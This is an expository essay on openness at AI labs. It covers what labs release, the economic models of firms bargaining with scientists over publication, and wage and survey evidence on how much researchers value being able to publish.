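# Openness as a recruiting tool and a limit on management at AI labs

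## What openness means at an AI lab and why researchers value it

At an artificial intelligence (AI) lab, openness means making research available to people outside the lab. Most of the leading labs are companies or parts of companies, and their competitors can use whatever they make public. Several labs have still released a great deal, partly to attract scientists. The scientists they want mostly trained at universities, where researchers normally publish their work, and some believe that research ought to be public no matter who pays for it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes many of today's leading AI companies as former research labs with cultures that prized openness. Meta's lab FAIR, which began in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, recruited on a promise of open publication that Meta has since narrowed.

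### Papers, code, weights and data

The word "open" covers four things that a lab can release. Papers describe methods and results. Code includes training code, which builds a model, and inference code, which only runs a finished one, and labs often treat the two differently. Weights are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The fourth is the data the model learned from, along with the details of how the lab trained it.

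The Model Openness Framework, a 2024 classification, divides openness more finely, into 17 components, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). The four divisions used here are enough to follow an argument about hiring, as long as the reader always checks which of the four a lab means.

Many people called Meta's Llama language models open source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight", because Meta let anyone download the weights and supplied inference code, but kept the training code and attached a restrictive licence. Meta also kept the training data private. A university group can therefore run Llama, study it, and adapt it to a language that Meta neglected, but it cannot rebuild Llama from scratch because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, that takes the training code and the data.

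Even strict definitions of openness can make an exception for training data. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for what counts as open-source software, accepts "sufficiently detailed information" about the data in place of the data itself, as *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) notes. A few organisations have released fully open models, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives the example of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab.

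A lab can also publish a paper but withhold the rest of the work, such as the code. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) checked whether the code was public for 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Their estimates imply that all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time and all-company teams about 49% of the time, though with only 94 papers the true gap could be much smaller or larger. All of these teams had published, so counting papers alone would miss this difference in openness.

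### Why scientists expect to publish

The classic account of the expectation of openness is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the American sociologist Robert Merton listed four norms that scientists hold one another to. One was "communism", by which he meant common ownership of findings. Because a finding builds on other people's work, it belongs to the whole community, and its discoverer can claim recognition for it but has no right to control its use. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and Merton thought scientists condemned it even when nobody gained by it. His example was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher. Later writers considered Cavendish somewhat selfish because he left important discoveries unpublished.

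Merton also saw that this norm would cause trouble in business, because it was incompatible with treating technology as private property. He noted that some scientists of his day had begun to take out patents to make sure the public could use their work.

Openness can cost scientists money, so the norm would probably not have lasted if they gained nothing from it. In *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, the economist Paul David (2003) explains that an employer can check whether a scientist turns up at the laboratory but can hardly check the quality of the thinking, so rewards have to follow results. Because a second paper reporting the same finding is worth very little, the reward goes to whoever got there first. Scientists establish that they were first by presenting the finding to people competent to judge it, and reputation, promotion, research funds and prizes all depend on that judgement.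 On this account, scientists publish to earn these rewards, whereas commercial researchers have reason to keep findings secret because profit comes from having something that others lack.

Openness also matters a lot to researchers who may change employers every few years, because a paper carries its authors' names and any future employer can read it. Only colleagues can see work in a company's private code base, so the next employer has to take their word for it. Public code can offer some of the same benefit as a paper. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, distinguishes the credit that papers earn in academic circles from the credit that well-kept code earns in technical and industrial ones. A researcher moving between companies might care more about the code.

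Researchers bring these habits with them when they join companies. Houssard cites an estimate that 70% of new doctorates in AI go directly into industry. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, still held the academic view after a decade at a technology company. In an argument with Elon Musk on X in May 2024, he wrote bluntly that research counts as science only if it is correct and reproducible, which requires a publication detailed enough for others to check. Houssard reads this as a restatement of Merton's norms.

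### Who decides what leaves the lab

University researchers usually decide for themselves when to release a paper, but a company owns its researchers' work and must approve its release. A lab's release policy is the rules and habits that govern what may be released, when, and with whose approval. Publication review is the check that a particular paper, code base or model must pass before release.

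A lab can turn publication review from a formality into an obstacle without announcing the change. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on changes at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the lab had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Researchers can still publish under these rules, but it takes longer and more people can block a paper.

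Releasing a model's weights is a different sort of decision from publishing a paper. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and stress that nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them. Top management tends to make a decision of that size, so a researcher may have real influence over which papers appear but almost none over whether a model's weights are released.

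Economists have treated publication as something a firm and its scientists bargain over. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) starts from a conflict between the two. Many scientists have a "taste for science", which includes valuing publication for its own sake, but what they disclose can hurt their employer.

### Career and principle

A researcher's reasons for wanting to publish make little difference until somebody tries to stop it. Merton warned against inferring scientists' motives from their conduct. He wrote that scientists follow a norm partly because breaking it brings penalties and partly because those who have absorbed it would feel conflicted if they broke it. He was discussing disinterestedness, another of his four norms, but the point also applies to openness. At a lab that publishes freely, a researcher who wants a good publication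 list and one who thinks secrecy is wrong behave the same way, so an outsider can't tell them apart.

If a lab delays every important paper by six months, a researcher concerned about their career will ask whether a rival group might publish first and whether the paper will be out before the next job search. The delay is a nuisance if the answers are reassuring, and otherwise the lab can compensate with more pay, more computing power or a better title. A researcher who thinks withholding results is wrong might put up with the delay, but none of this compensation would resolve their objection.

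One complaint about DeepMind's rules is based on principle and doesn't mention careers. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former DeepMind researcher who told the Financial Times that the company now cared "less about getting research results out for the general public good". However, the researcher had already left, and so risked much less by objecting than a current employee would.

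Researchers can also have principled reasons to oppose release. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily than from a closed one. For that reason, a scientist who would never withhold a paper might think it reckless to publish the weights of a dangerous model, and might be glad when the lab stops doing so.

The same distinction applies to labs. Principled openness is support for openness that a person or lab maintains even when it goes against their interests. Contingent openness lasts only while it serves some other aim. Besiroglu and colleagues list many reasons a company might publish research or release code, such as to recruit, to impress investors and customers, to stop competitors from patenting an idea, and to have outsiders test and improve the work for free. For recruiting, they also name alternatives, including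 salaries, computing resources and private datasets. All of these reasons for openness are contingent, because each applies only until the company finds a cheaper way to achieve the same aim.

Contingent openness can be very generous and last for years, and while it lasts it looks the same as principled openness. Public declarations do little to distinguish the two. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter in defence of open-weight models. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only some days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Signing the letter did not commit either company to releasing anything.

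### Two claims about openness and researchers

People who expect scientists to keep AI labs open rely on two claims. The recruiting claim is that openness attracts researchers whom money alone would not. The control claim is that those researchers, once hired, can stop the lab's leaders from abandoning openness. The recruiting claim can be true while the control claim is false, even though people who came for openness will presumably defend it. An example with invented numbers shows how.

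Suppose a lab has 20 researchers, each of whom turned down an extra $200,000 a year elsewhere in order to publish. Openness helped recruit all 20, and it saves the lab $4 million a year in wages. The lab's leaders then calculate that competitors who read its papers are costing it $50 million a year. If they stop publishing and pay every researcher the missing $200,000, the lab comes out $46 million a year ahead. If ten of the researchers refuse the money on principle and leave, and the lab replaces them at the full market wage, the wage bill is the same. Ending publication still pays unless losing those ten people costs the lab more than $46 million a year, or an average of $4.6 million each.

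For most employees in most industries that would settle the question, but in AI it might not, because a few researchers are worth sums of that order to their employers. Curi reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. So the control claim depends on how hard the objectors are to replace, how many would leave, and whether the leaders believe they would. It also depends on whether any lab with enough computing power is still open, because otherwise a researcher who leaves over secrecy gives up the job without gaining openness.

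The control claim could also be true without the recruiting claim, since people who came for the money can have leverage too. According to Curi, researchers at OpenAI criticised a political group that opposed their views on AI policy, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then dropped a planned $25 million donation to it. Staff also say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It is hard to say how much of that change they caused, because executives were also facing a political backlash and a run of safety incidents. There were limits to what the company would tolerate, and it fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. These disputes were about safety and politics. A demand to publish is harder to accept in one respect, because publishing gives competitors something valuable, so leaders who would give way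 over a donation might well refuse.

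## What economic theory predicts about openness, pay and bargaining power

Whether a lab's leaders give way to researchers who want to publish depends partly on what publishing is worth to each side. Economists put both values in dollars to compare them. The dollar figures in the worked examples are illustrative unless they come from a named author.

### What a researcher gives up to publish

Suppose a researcher has offers from two labs that differ only in openness and pay. The open lab lets staff publish papers and pays $150,000 a year, while the closed lab pays $200,000. The researcher takes the open job if openness is worth at least $50,000 a year to them. Someone who values it at $80,000 takes the open job and is $30,000 a year better off than at the closed lab, but someone who values it at $20,000 takes the closed job.

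The $50,000 gap is a compensating differential, which is pay that a worker gives up for a pleasant feature of a job or gains for an unpleasant one. It measures what openness is worth to a researcher who finds the two offers about equally attractive, but not how much more pay researchers who value openness more would have given up. If a lab stops publishing and raises everyone's pay by $50,000, the undecided researcher is no worse off, but one with a v of $80,000 is worse off by the equivalent of $30,000 a year.

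The pay gap can also understate how much researchers value publishing. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) estimated the discount at about 25% for a sample of biologists. He also points out that publishing may make researchers more productive, because those who take part in scientific exchange hear of discoveries earlier. Researchers who can credibly threaten to take another offer will get a share of that gain. Suppose publishing adds $60,000 a year to what a researcher produces, and the researcher bargains for a third of it, or $20,000. If the researcher values publishing at $50,000 a year, the open lab pays only $30,000 less than the closed one. With a bigger productivity gain, the open lab might pay more than the closed one, even though its researchers value publishing highly.

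### When openness pays for the firm

A profit-maximising lab stays open as long as the benefits exceed what it loses when rivals use its published or released work. The benefits are savings on pay, better recruits, and contributions from outsiders, such as improvements to its public code.

As in the earlier example with 20 researchers, savings on pay may be small next to the leakage cost. If 100 researchers each accept $50,000 a year less, a lab saves $5 million. If leakage costs it $300 million, better recruits and outside contributions have to be worth the other $295 million for openness to break even. Savings on pay rise with the number of researchers, while the leakage cost rises with the profit that rivals could take.

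In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) make a similar point with an imaginary drug that will be worth $10 billion only if ten stages of research all succeed. Scientists cost $200,000 a year in a firm that directs their work and $100,000 in a university, where they choose it. Success at the first stage is worth only about $10 million, because the later stages will probably fail, so halving the salary bill matters. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with the payoff. The model is about freedom to choose research questions, not freedom to publish, but the same reasoning applies to both. Openness is a cheap way to reward scientists while their work is far from the market, but it becomes expensive as the work gets closer. A lab that published freely for years and stopped once it had something to sell may therefore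 not have changed its priorities.

Gans and colleagues, discussed earlier, model the trade-off as a bargain between a firm and a scientist over a single project. The scientist gets pay plus the value of whatever the firm lets them publish. The firm gets its profit minus pay, research costs and the expected loss from imitation, which is the probability that a competitor enters the market times the profit the firm would then lose. Publishing raises that probability. Because the two sides negotiate pay and publication together, they do best by choosing the amount of publication that maximizes their combined gain and using pay to divide it. They agree to publish only if the value to the scientist exceeds the increase in the firm's expected loss.

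Suppose publishing a paper is worth $50,000 to its author and raises the chance of imitation by one percentage point. If imitation would cost the firm $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000, so publishing leaves the two sides $30,000 better off in total. If they have equal bargaining power, the scientist accepts $35,000 less in pay and each side gains $15,000. If imitation would instead cost the firm $200 million, the expected loss is $2 million and the paper stays unpublished, even though publishing is still worth $50,000 to the scientist.

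A firm whose patent keeps imitators out loses little by publishing, so Gans and colleagues conclude that stronger patents should lead to more papers. This would explain why companies publish so much in pharmaceuticals, where patents are strong. They also cite Human Genome Sciences, which published 52 research articles in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004, after the rules for gene patents became more demanding. One company's record is thin evidence, and in the abstract of the 2017 journal version they claim that stronger protection leads to openness only under some conditions. For an AI lab, the loss from leakage therefore depends on whether anything except secrecy would stop a rival from using a published method.

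### Researchers whom a lab cannot replace

The comparison changes if a few researchers matter far more than the rest. Suppose that closing would gain a lab $200 million a year, even after it loses the savings on pay that openness brings, and that five of its researchers each bring in $50 million a year more than any replacement would. If all five would leave, the lab would lose $250 million a year and should stay open. If only three would leave, it would lose $150 million and would still gain by closing.

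But the leaders could instead pay the five to put up with secrecy. If each of them values openness at $5 million a year, raises totalling $25 million keep them all, and the lab is still $175 million ahead. Closing stops being worthwhile only if the five would need more than $40 million a year each.

In the model of Gans and colleagues, too, bargaining power affects how the two sides divide the gains but not whether the research is published, as long as pay can adjust. In the example with the $2 million expected loss, a scientist with all the bargaining power could insist on publishing, but would do better to accept money not to publish. Ahmad (2022) argues instead, in *The Big Reveal*, that firms publish more when a shortage of scientists gives the scientists more bargaining power. Both could be right if pay can't adjust freely, for example because a company has a fixed salary scale and must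 offer its best people something other than money.

Some researchers might also refuse to give up openness for any sum. Aghion and colleagues allow for scientists who would not work in the private sector at any wage, and note that these scientists never appear in wage comparisons because firms never make them an offer. A researcher inside a company could feel the same way about secrecy. For that researcher, v has no upper limit, which is about as close as this kind of theory comes to principled openness. So researchers can keep a lab open against its financial interest only if they are hard to replace and hard to sway with money.

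Leaders can't observe v directly. A researcher who wants a raise has reason to exaggerate how much they value publishing, and one who would refuse every offer may struggle to prove it. The leaders might therefore end the lab's openness expecting that higher pay will keep its best scientists, and find out too late that it won't.

### Promises that a lab can break after hiring

Gans and colleagues assume that the two sides settle their terms before a project starts, and do not consider that the firm might later break them. In practice, the researcher accepts lower pay from the first month, while the lab grants permission to publish later, one paper at a time. The contract fixes the salary but rarely guarantees that a paper will pass publication review.

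Aghion and colleagues define private research by this inability to commit. Once scientists have joined a firm, its owner can direct them towards the most profitable work, for instance by buying laboratory equipment that is no use for anything else. The scientists in the model expect this, so they demand higher pay from the start. Universities can more believably promise not to direct scientists' work. Aghion and colleagues suspect this is because administrators at a non-profit gain much less from doing so than a chief executive does.

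A promise of openness therefore saves a lab money only to the extent that recruits believe it. A researcher might value openness at $50,000 a year and plan to stay for four years, but expect the lab to stop being open after two. Openness is then worth $100,000 to them over the four years instead of $200,000, so they will give up at most $25,000 a year in pay. A small pay discount might mean that researchers care little about publishing, or that they care a lot but don't trust the lab.

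Researchers who did trust the lab may still find it hard to leave. They may lose shares they would receive only if they stayed, or have to abandon a half-finished project, and some hold visas that depend on their employer. Suppose moving to another open lab at the same salary costs a researcher a one-time $90,000. If openness is worth $60,000 a year to this researcher, recovering that cost takes 18 months. The lab can therefore give up openness without raising pay, and anyone in this position who already planned to leave within 18 months will still stay until then.

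Firms can bind themselves to some extent. Gans and colleagues mention an agreement in which Twitter gave its employees significant control over the future use of patents on their inventions, including a commitment not to use the patents for opportunistic lawsuits. A similar clause for publishing papers would probably be harder to write, because the lab would want exceptions for security and customers' data, and a few broad exceptions would let it block almost anything. Releasing one model's weights also does not commit a lab to releasing the next model's.

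### Exit and voice

Researchers whose contracts don't protect openness have to defend it themselves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or object from inside, which he called voice. Researchers at a lab that is restricting publication might complain to the head of research or organise a petition, or they might take a job elsewhere. Leaders have more reason to listen to objections when they think the researchers will otherwise leave.

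A researcher's threat to leave over openness will influence a lab's leaders only if they believe the researcher would really go. They have little reason to believe this of someone whose only other offers come from closed labs.

The threat to leave usually has to be a joint one as well, because most labs can cope with losing one person. Suppose a lab would gain $200 million by closing its research, and replacing a researcher costs $2 million. Thirty separate resignations would cost $60 million, which is not enough to change the decision. But if all thirty work on the same model, and losing them together delays it by a year at a cost of $250 million, the leaders should back down. Getting thirty people to act together is difficult, though, because each would be better off if others made the threat. Those who make it risk their careers, while everyone at the lab can go on publishing if it succeeds,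 including those who didn't take part.

Hirschman also saw that exit can undermine voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. His example was the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though they faced competition from trucks. The customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to trucks, and losing them barely affected the railways, which could rely on public money. A research lab inside a very profitable company may be in a similar position, since the parent company can fund it for years after its best-known scientists have left. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, can slow such departures by keeping some people inside and arguing for longer than their own interest would justify.

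### Who is left after a lab closes

The example of a 100-person lab shows how much departures can change staff opinion. Unlike the open lab in the first example, this lab pays as well as its closed rivals, so it employs both people who don't care about openness and people who care a lot. Their values of v are evenly spread from $0 to $100,000, with an average of $50,000.

The lab now stops publishing and gives everyone a $40,000 raise. Another open lab is willing to hire any of them at their old salary. Ignoring moving costs, the 60 researchers with a v above $40,000 gain by leaving. The average v among the 40 who stay is $20,000, down from $50,000 for the original 100. If the leaders then offered to restore publication in exchange for taking back the raise, none of the 40 would gain by accepting, because none has a v above $40,000. The 60 replacements would be unlikely to push for it either,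 since they knew the lab was closed when they joined.

Moving costs reduce the number of people who leave. If they are equivalent to $20,000 a year, only the 40 people with a v above $60,000 leave, and the average v among those who stay is $30,000. Twenty of the remaining 60 would still prefer the old terms. They can complain, but the leaders already know that they chose not to resign over the change.

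The argument so far treats all researchers as equally good. In Stern's model, abler scientists value taking part in open science more, because a few people win most of the credit for discoveries. If that is true of AI, the 60 who leave include most of the lab's best researchers. This ought to make leaders more hesitant to end the lab's openness. Once they have done so, though, the lab has lost its most influential researchers as well as those with the strongest views.

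### Closed rivals, departing knowledge and reputation

The selection example assumes that another open lab is hiring. If every other lab with enough computing power offers only the old salary and none of them is open, nobody leaves, because staying pays $40,000 more. The sixty people who are worse off than before the change all stay, so anyone who judged the policy by counting resignations would wrongly conclude that the staff didn't mind. Universities still publish, but a researcher who moved to one might have to give up computing power as well as pay.

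The value of publishing may fall as other labs stop publishing. In an extended version of their model, Gans and colleagues let scientists care about citations, which they receive only if later researchers publish too. If everyone expects others to stop publishing, scientists have less to gain from publishing now. The model can then settle into lasting secrecy even where lasting openness was also possible. A researcher's v could therefore fall because fewer people would cite their papers, even if their opinion of science stayed the same.

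A second objection favours the researchers. A lab that stops publishing to protect its knowledge may still lose some of it when scientists leave. If departing scientists take a third of what the papers would have revealed to a rival, a lab that expected to avoid $300 million in leakage avoids only $200 million, and it also has to replace the scientists. Confidentiality agreements and, where the law allows them, non-compete clauses limit this loss, but scientists still remember which approaches failed. However, a departing scientist takes this knowledge to one new employer, whereas a paper would have given it to all of them.

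A lab that breaks its promise may damage its reputation and have to pay more for every future recruit. This is probably the main reason an informal promise has any value, but the penalty is limited. If the lab with 100 researchers permanently loses its whole $5 million yearly saving on pay, the loss is equivalent to $50 million today at a 10% annual discount rate. Leakage that costs $300 million a year would exceed that in about two months. Reputation matters more if the lost recruits would have included somebody irreplaceable, or if scientists start to doubt the lab's other promises, such as access to computing power. It matters less to a lab that doesn't expect to publish again and so no longer needs a reputation for openness.

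### Evidence that would settle the two claims

If openness helps labs recruit, the same researcher should accept lower pay from a lab that allows publication than from one that doesn't. Comparing average salaries across labs won't show this, because the open labs may have hired better scientists, who could earn more anywhere. A lab that stops allowing publication should have to pay more to attract recruits of the same quality.

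The control claim is harder to test because leaders who expect a mass resignation may never announce the change that would cause it. An open lab with no visible conflict might have powerful researchers, or leaders who lose nothing by publishing. The useful cases are therefore labs where secrecy had become profitable but the staff still wanted to publish. If researchers have real control, some of these labs should have stayed open or backed down after objections, while labs with more replaceable staff became secretive. If openness depends on business conditions, publication should decline as the commercial stakes rise, starting with the work closest to products, while papers on remote subjects might continue for years.

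Where researchers go can also help show why they left. Those who resign over secrecy should tend to move to places that publish, even for less money, and to leave fairly soon after their lab restricts publication. A move to a closed competitor for higher pay suggests another motive, whatever the researcher says about openness. A lack of resignations means little unless an open lab was hiring at the time. If many researchers leave for open labs but their old lab keeps its new policy, they have regained the freedom to publish without gaining any control over the lab they left.

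## What wage comparisons and surveys show about the value of publishing

The best way to learn what publishing is worth to researchers would be to offer one person the same job with and without permission to publish, and compare the salaries they would accept. Stern came fairly close to this with real job offers. Between June 1998 and June 1999, he surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent work, most of them finishing postdoctoral posts. He found them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website for biologists, and nearly all of them answered before starting their new jobs. Of the 107 who replied, he kept the 66 with at least two research job offers. Their 166 offers came from companies, government labs, medical centres and universities, and the average salary was about $62,000.

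### Comparing offers to the same person

Stern needed scientists with several job offers because better scientists tend to get better terms in every respect. Suppose a strong biologist could earn $100,000 at a firm that forbids publishing or $80,000 at one that allows it, while a weaker biologist could earn $60,000 or $48,000. Each would give up 20% of their pay to publish. But if the strong biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that forbids it, anyone who sees only their salaries will conclude that the firm that allows publishing pays a third more.

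To avoid this, Stern compared each biologist's offers only with that biologist's other offers. He gave each person a "fixed effect", which works like a personal baseline salary, and measured how far each offer fell above or below it. Talent that all employers can see raises all of a biologist's offers, so it doesn't affect the differences between them.

Without the personal baselines, offers that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. With them, the same offers paid about 24% less, close to Stern's headline figure of 25%. The 25% figure comes from the 1999 working paper. The abstract of Stern's 2004 journal article reports a negative relationship between pay and openness to science but gives no figure.

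The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a discount of about 5% to one of about 38%. It falls to 16% when Stern controls for the type of employer, and to 13% when he also excludes universities and postdoctoral posts. The 13% figure is probably the most relevant to an AI company, but it is only marginally statistically significant.

Also, only about ten of the offers, or 9%, did not allow publishing. A biologist's offers reveal a price for publishing only if that person had at least one offer of each kind, so the result depends on about ten people at most.

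Some of the discount may also be for the freedom to choose research projects rather than for publishing. Offers that let biologists continue their current research paid about 22% less than their other offers. When Stern accounted for several job features at once, the discount for continuing research was still 16%, but the discount for permission to publish shrank to 6% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Employers that allow one often allow the other, so the two effects are hard to separate with so few offers. If freedom to choose projects accounts for much of the effect, a lab could restrict publication and keep most of its savings on pay, as long as it still let scientists choose their projects.

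Closed jobs might also pay more because they are worse in ways that Stern didn't measure. But accounting for signing bonuses, stock options and promotion prospects barely changed his estimate.

### A taste for science or a ticket of admission

Stern's estimate combines the two effects on pay described in the previous section. Scientists' taste for science lowers pay at open firms, while the productivity gain from publishing, which Stern calls a "ticket of admission" to the scientific community, can raise it. The discount suggests that taste had the stronger effect on the biologists' pay. But it is a poor measure of how much the productivity gain was worth to the companies, because they may have kept most of it rather than passing it on in pay.

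Some of the apparent productivity gain from letting scientists publish could come from paying them less. Stern cites Henderson and Cockburn's finding that drug companies that encouraged publication were about 40% more productive in research. If such a company pays scientists 20% less, and salaries make up two-thirds of its research budget, it can hire nearly 15% more scientists for the same money. Stern estimates that this alone would explain roughly 40% of the measured advantage.

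Better recruits could explain some of the rest. In Stern's sample, biologists with higher personal wage baselines were somewhat more likely to accept a job that allowed publishing, with a correlation of 0.24. Stern calls this result preliminary, but it bears directly on the recruiting claim because it concerns jobs that people actually took.

An apparent taste for science could be career planning. Stern tried to rule this out by asking biologists to rank their job offers. Among offers that ranked equally for career advancement, those with a better research environment or more freedom to choose projects still tended to rank lower for pay. He couldn't do the same for publishing because the wording of that question produced too few usable answers.

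### The price that PhD candidates put on publishing

In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked about hypothetical jobs in a much larger survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. The method is clearest in *The Price of Silence*, which describes an earlier version with 1,400 life scientists. Each person gave the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Someone who would accept $100,000 for a job that allowed publishing but wanted $118,000 for one that didn't valued publishing at 18% of the lower salary.

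That was the median price in the larger survey, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). About 24% of the candidates would have given up publishing for nothing, while some would not have given it up for almost any salary. Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, the share willing to give it up for nothing was more than a third.

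If a closed salary is 18% above the open one, the open salary is 15% below the closed one, so the median is close to Stern's 13% for non-academic offers. The match may be a coincidence. When closed employers are rare, they can hire the people who mind secrecy least and shouldn't have to pay the median premium. Only about one in eleven of Stern's offers was closed. If a quarter of his biologists had been indifferent to publishing, as a quarter of the PhD candidates were, closed employers could have hired from that group and paid almost no premium. They may have paid more because they couldn't tell which applicants were indifferent, or Stern's few closed offers may have been unusual.

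Sauermann and Roach also say that a firm can keep its research secret fairly cheaply by attracting scientists who care little about publishing, but that those scientists tend to be less able. Candidates required more extra pay to give up publishing if they rated their own ability highly, were at top institutions, wanted recognition from their peers, or wanted to contribute to society. Those who cared more about money required less extra pay.

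*Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011), a working paper by Sauermann and Roach on the 1,400 life scientists, found that the abler ones expected higher pay whether or not they could publish. For example, an average candidate might want $100,000 from an open employer and $110,000 from a closed one, while a very good candidate might want $130,000 and $160,000. The open employer would then have a $10,000 advantage in hiring the average candidate and a $30,000 advantage in hiring the very good one. If AI researchers are similar, publishing helps a lab most in hiring the people it most wants.

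*The Price of Silence* reports that scientists who valued papers mainly for their worth in the job market asked for a smaller premium to give up publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This fits the earlier distinction between career and principle. It also means that a lab's savings may not last. As Sauermann and Roach point out, scientists who accept less pay to build a reputation may later use it to demand more, or to leave.

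Some of the life scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden, so a company that wants papers may have to pay staff to write them. This reverses the usual account, in which scientists want to publish and a secretive employer stops them.

All of these estimates come from people imagining a job, who gave up no actual pay when they answered. PhD candidates have spent years among academics who treat publishing as the mark of a good scientist, so they may exaggerate how much they would give up for it. But most have never had an employer block a paper, and they might mind more than they expect. The survey's advantage over Stern's study is its larger sample, since Stern had real job offers but few of them.

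### Who chooses industry

Companies also recruit from a group that already cares less about publishing. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 science and engineering PhD students about their career preferences. Their measures of taste for science included the desire for independence, publishing and peer recognition, and interest in basic research. Students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to finished products.

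This weakens the control claim, since a company that hires from the usual pool will have fewer people willing to fight over publication. It is less of a problem for the recruiting claim, because a company that promises openness may attract scientists who would otherwise have stayed at a university, and they probably value publishing more than people who apply to companies anyway.

It is unclear how far this sorting holds in AI. If most new AI PhDs go directly into industry, as Houssard's figure suggests, companies must be hiring many people who would have become academics in another field. The students' interest in resources is one explanation. A researcher with a strong taste for science may still choose a company for its computing power. That researcher would probably object to secrecy but be less likely to resign over it.

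### What AI researchers say about papers and models

Surveys have asked AI researchers whether they favour openness, which is easier to answer than how much pay they would give up for it. The newest large survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In June and July 2024, they invited about 99,500 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The researchers deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so respondents may have had different kinds of release in mind.

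People can agree with a statement without feeling strongly about it. The same survey asked people to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 0.6% of the 3,718 answers concerned a lack of transparency about how models are developed and used, and 3.9% concerned the concentration of power in a few companies or other actors. The most common worry, at 10.6%, was malicious use, which is also one of the main arguments against releasing weights. But the question was about AI in general, so someone who would strongly object to their employer blocking a paper could easily have named a different worry, such as misinformation.

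Only an older survey separates the different things a lab can release. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each rated how openly researchers should share three parts of their work, chosen at random from a list. A score of 3 meant that researchers should be encouraged to share it, 4 that they needed a very strong reason not to, and 5 that they must share it every time. The average scores were as follows.

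| Part of the research | All | Academia | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

Researchers strongly supported sharing what goes into a paper, but support for sharing anything else was much weaker. About 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said so of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between academia and industry. The largest gap, about half a point on trained models, is based on only 42 industry responses. On these figures, a lab would offend nearly all of its researchers by blocking papers, but far fewer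 by publishing papers and keeping its weights private. Opinions on weights may well have changed since 2019, when few people outside the field had used a large language model.

Most of the researchers also accepted some limits on publishing. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", 59% agreed and 33% disagreed. The survey defined this as serious discussion of the ethical implications of publishing, so the result doesn't show that researchers would accept a company delaying papers for commercial reasons. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have higher priority, were more likely to favour review but were not noticeably less keen on sharing research.

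Both surveys probably overstate support for openness inside companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found their respondents through publicly posted papers, and Zhang and colleagues through conference papers, so neither could easily reach people whose employers had stopped them publishing or people who had happily given it up. Also, 77% of respondents to the 2024 survey worked at universities or research organisations.

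Evidence on what researchers would do if their employer stopped publishing would help test the control claim. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question about military work. They found that 31% of those asked would resign or threaten to if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 2.5% for military logistics, such as moving supplies. Researchers evidently don't threaten to leave over everything they dislike, and neither survey measured how many would do so over secrecy.

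### Applying the discount to very large offers

Stern's biologists chose between salaries in the tens of thousands of dollars, and a quarter of the average offer was about $15,000. The most sought-after AI researchers now choose between offers worth millions. Openness may still influence that choice, depending on how its value to researchers changes as pay rises, but neither Stern's data nor the survey of PhD candidates covers pay that high.

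If publishing is worth a fixed sum, such as $20,000 a year, it hardly matters to someone earning $5 million. But if it is worth a fixed share of pay, the median price of 18% comes to $900,000 a year for that person, which would give an open lab a real advantage. There is some reason to expect the value to rise with income, since someone who is already rich gains little from another million dollars and can afford to turn it down.

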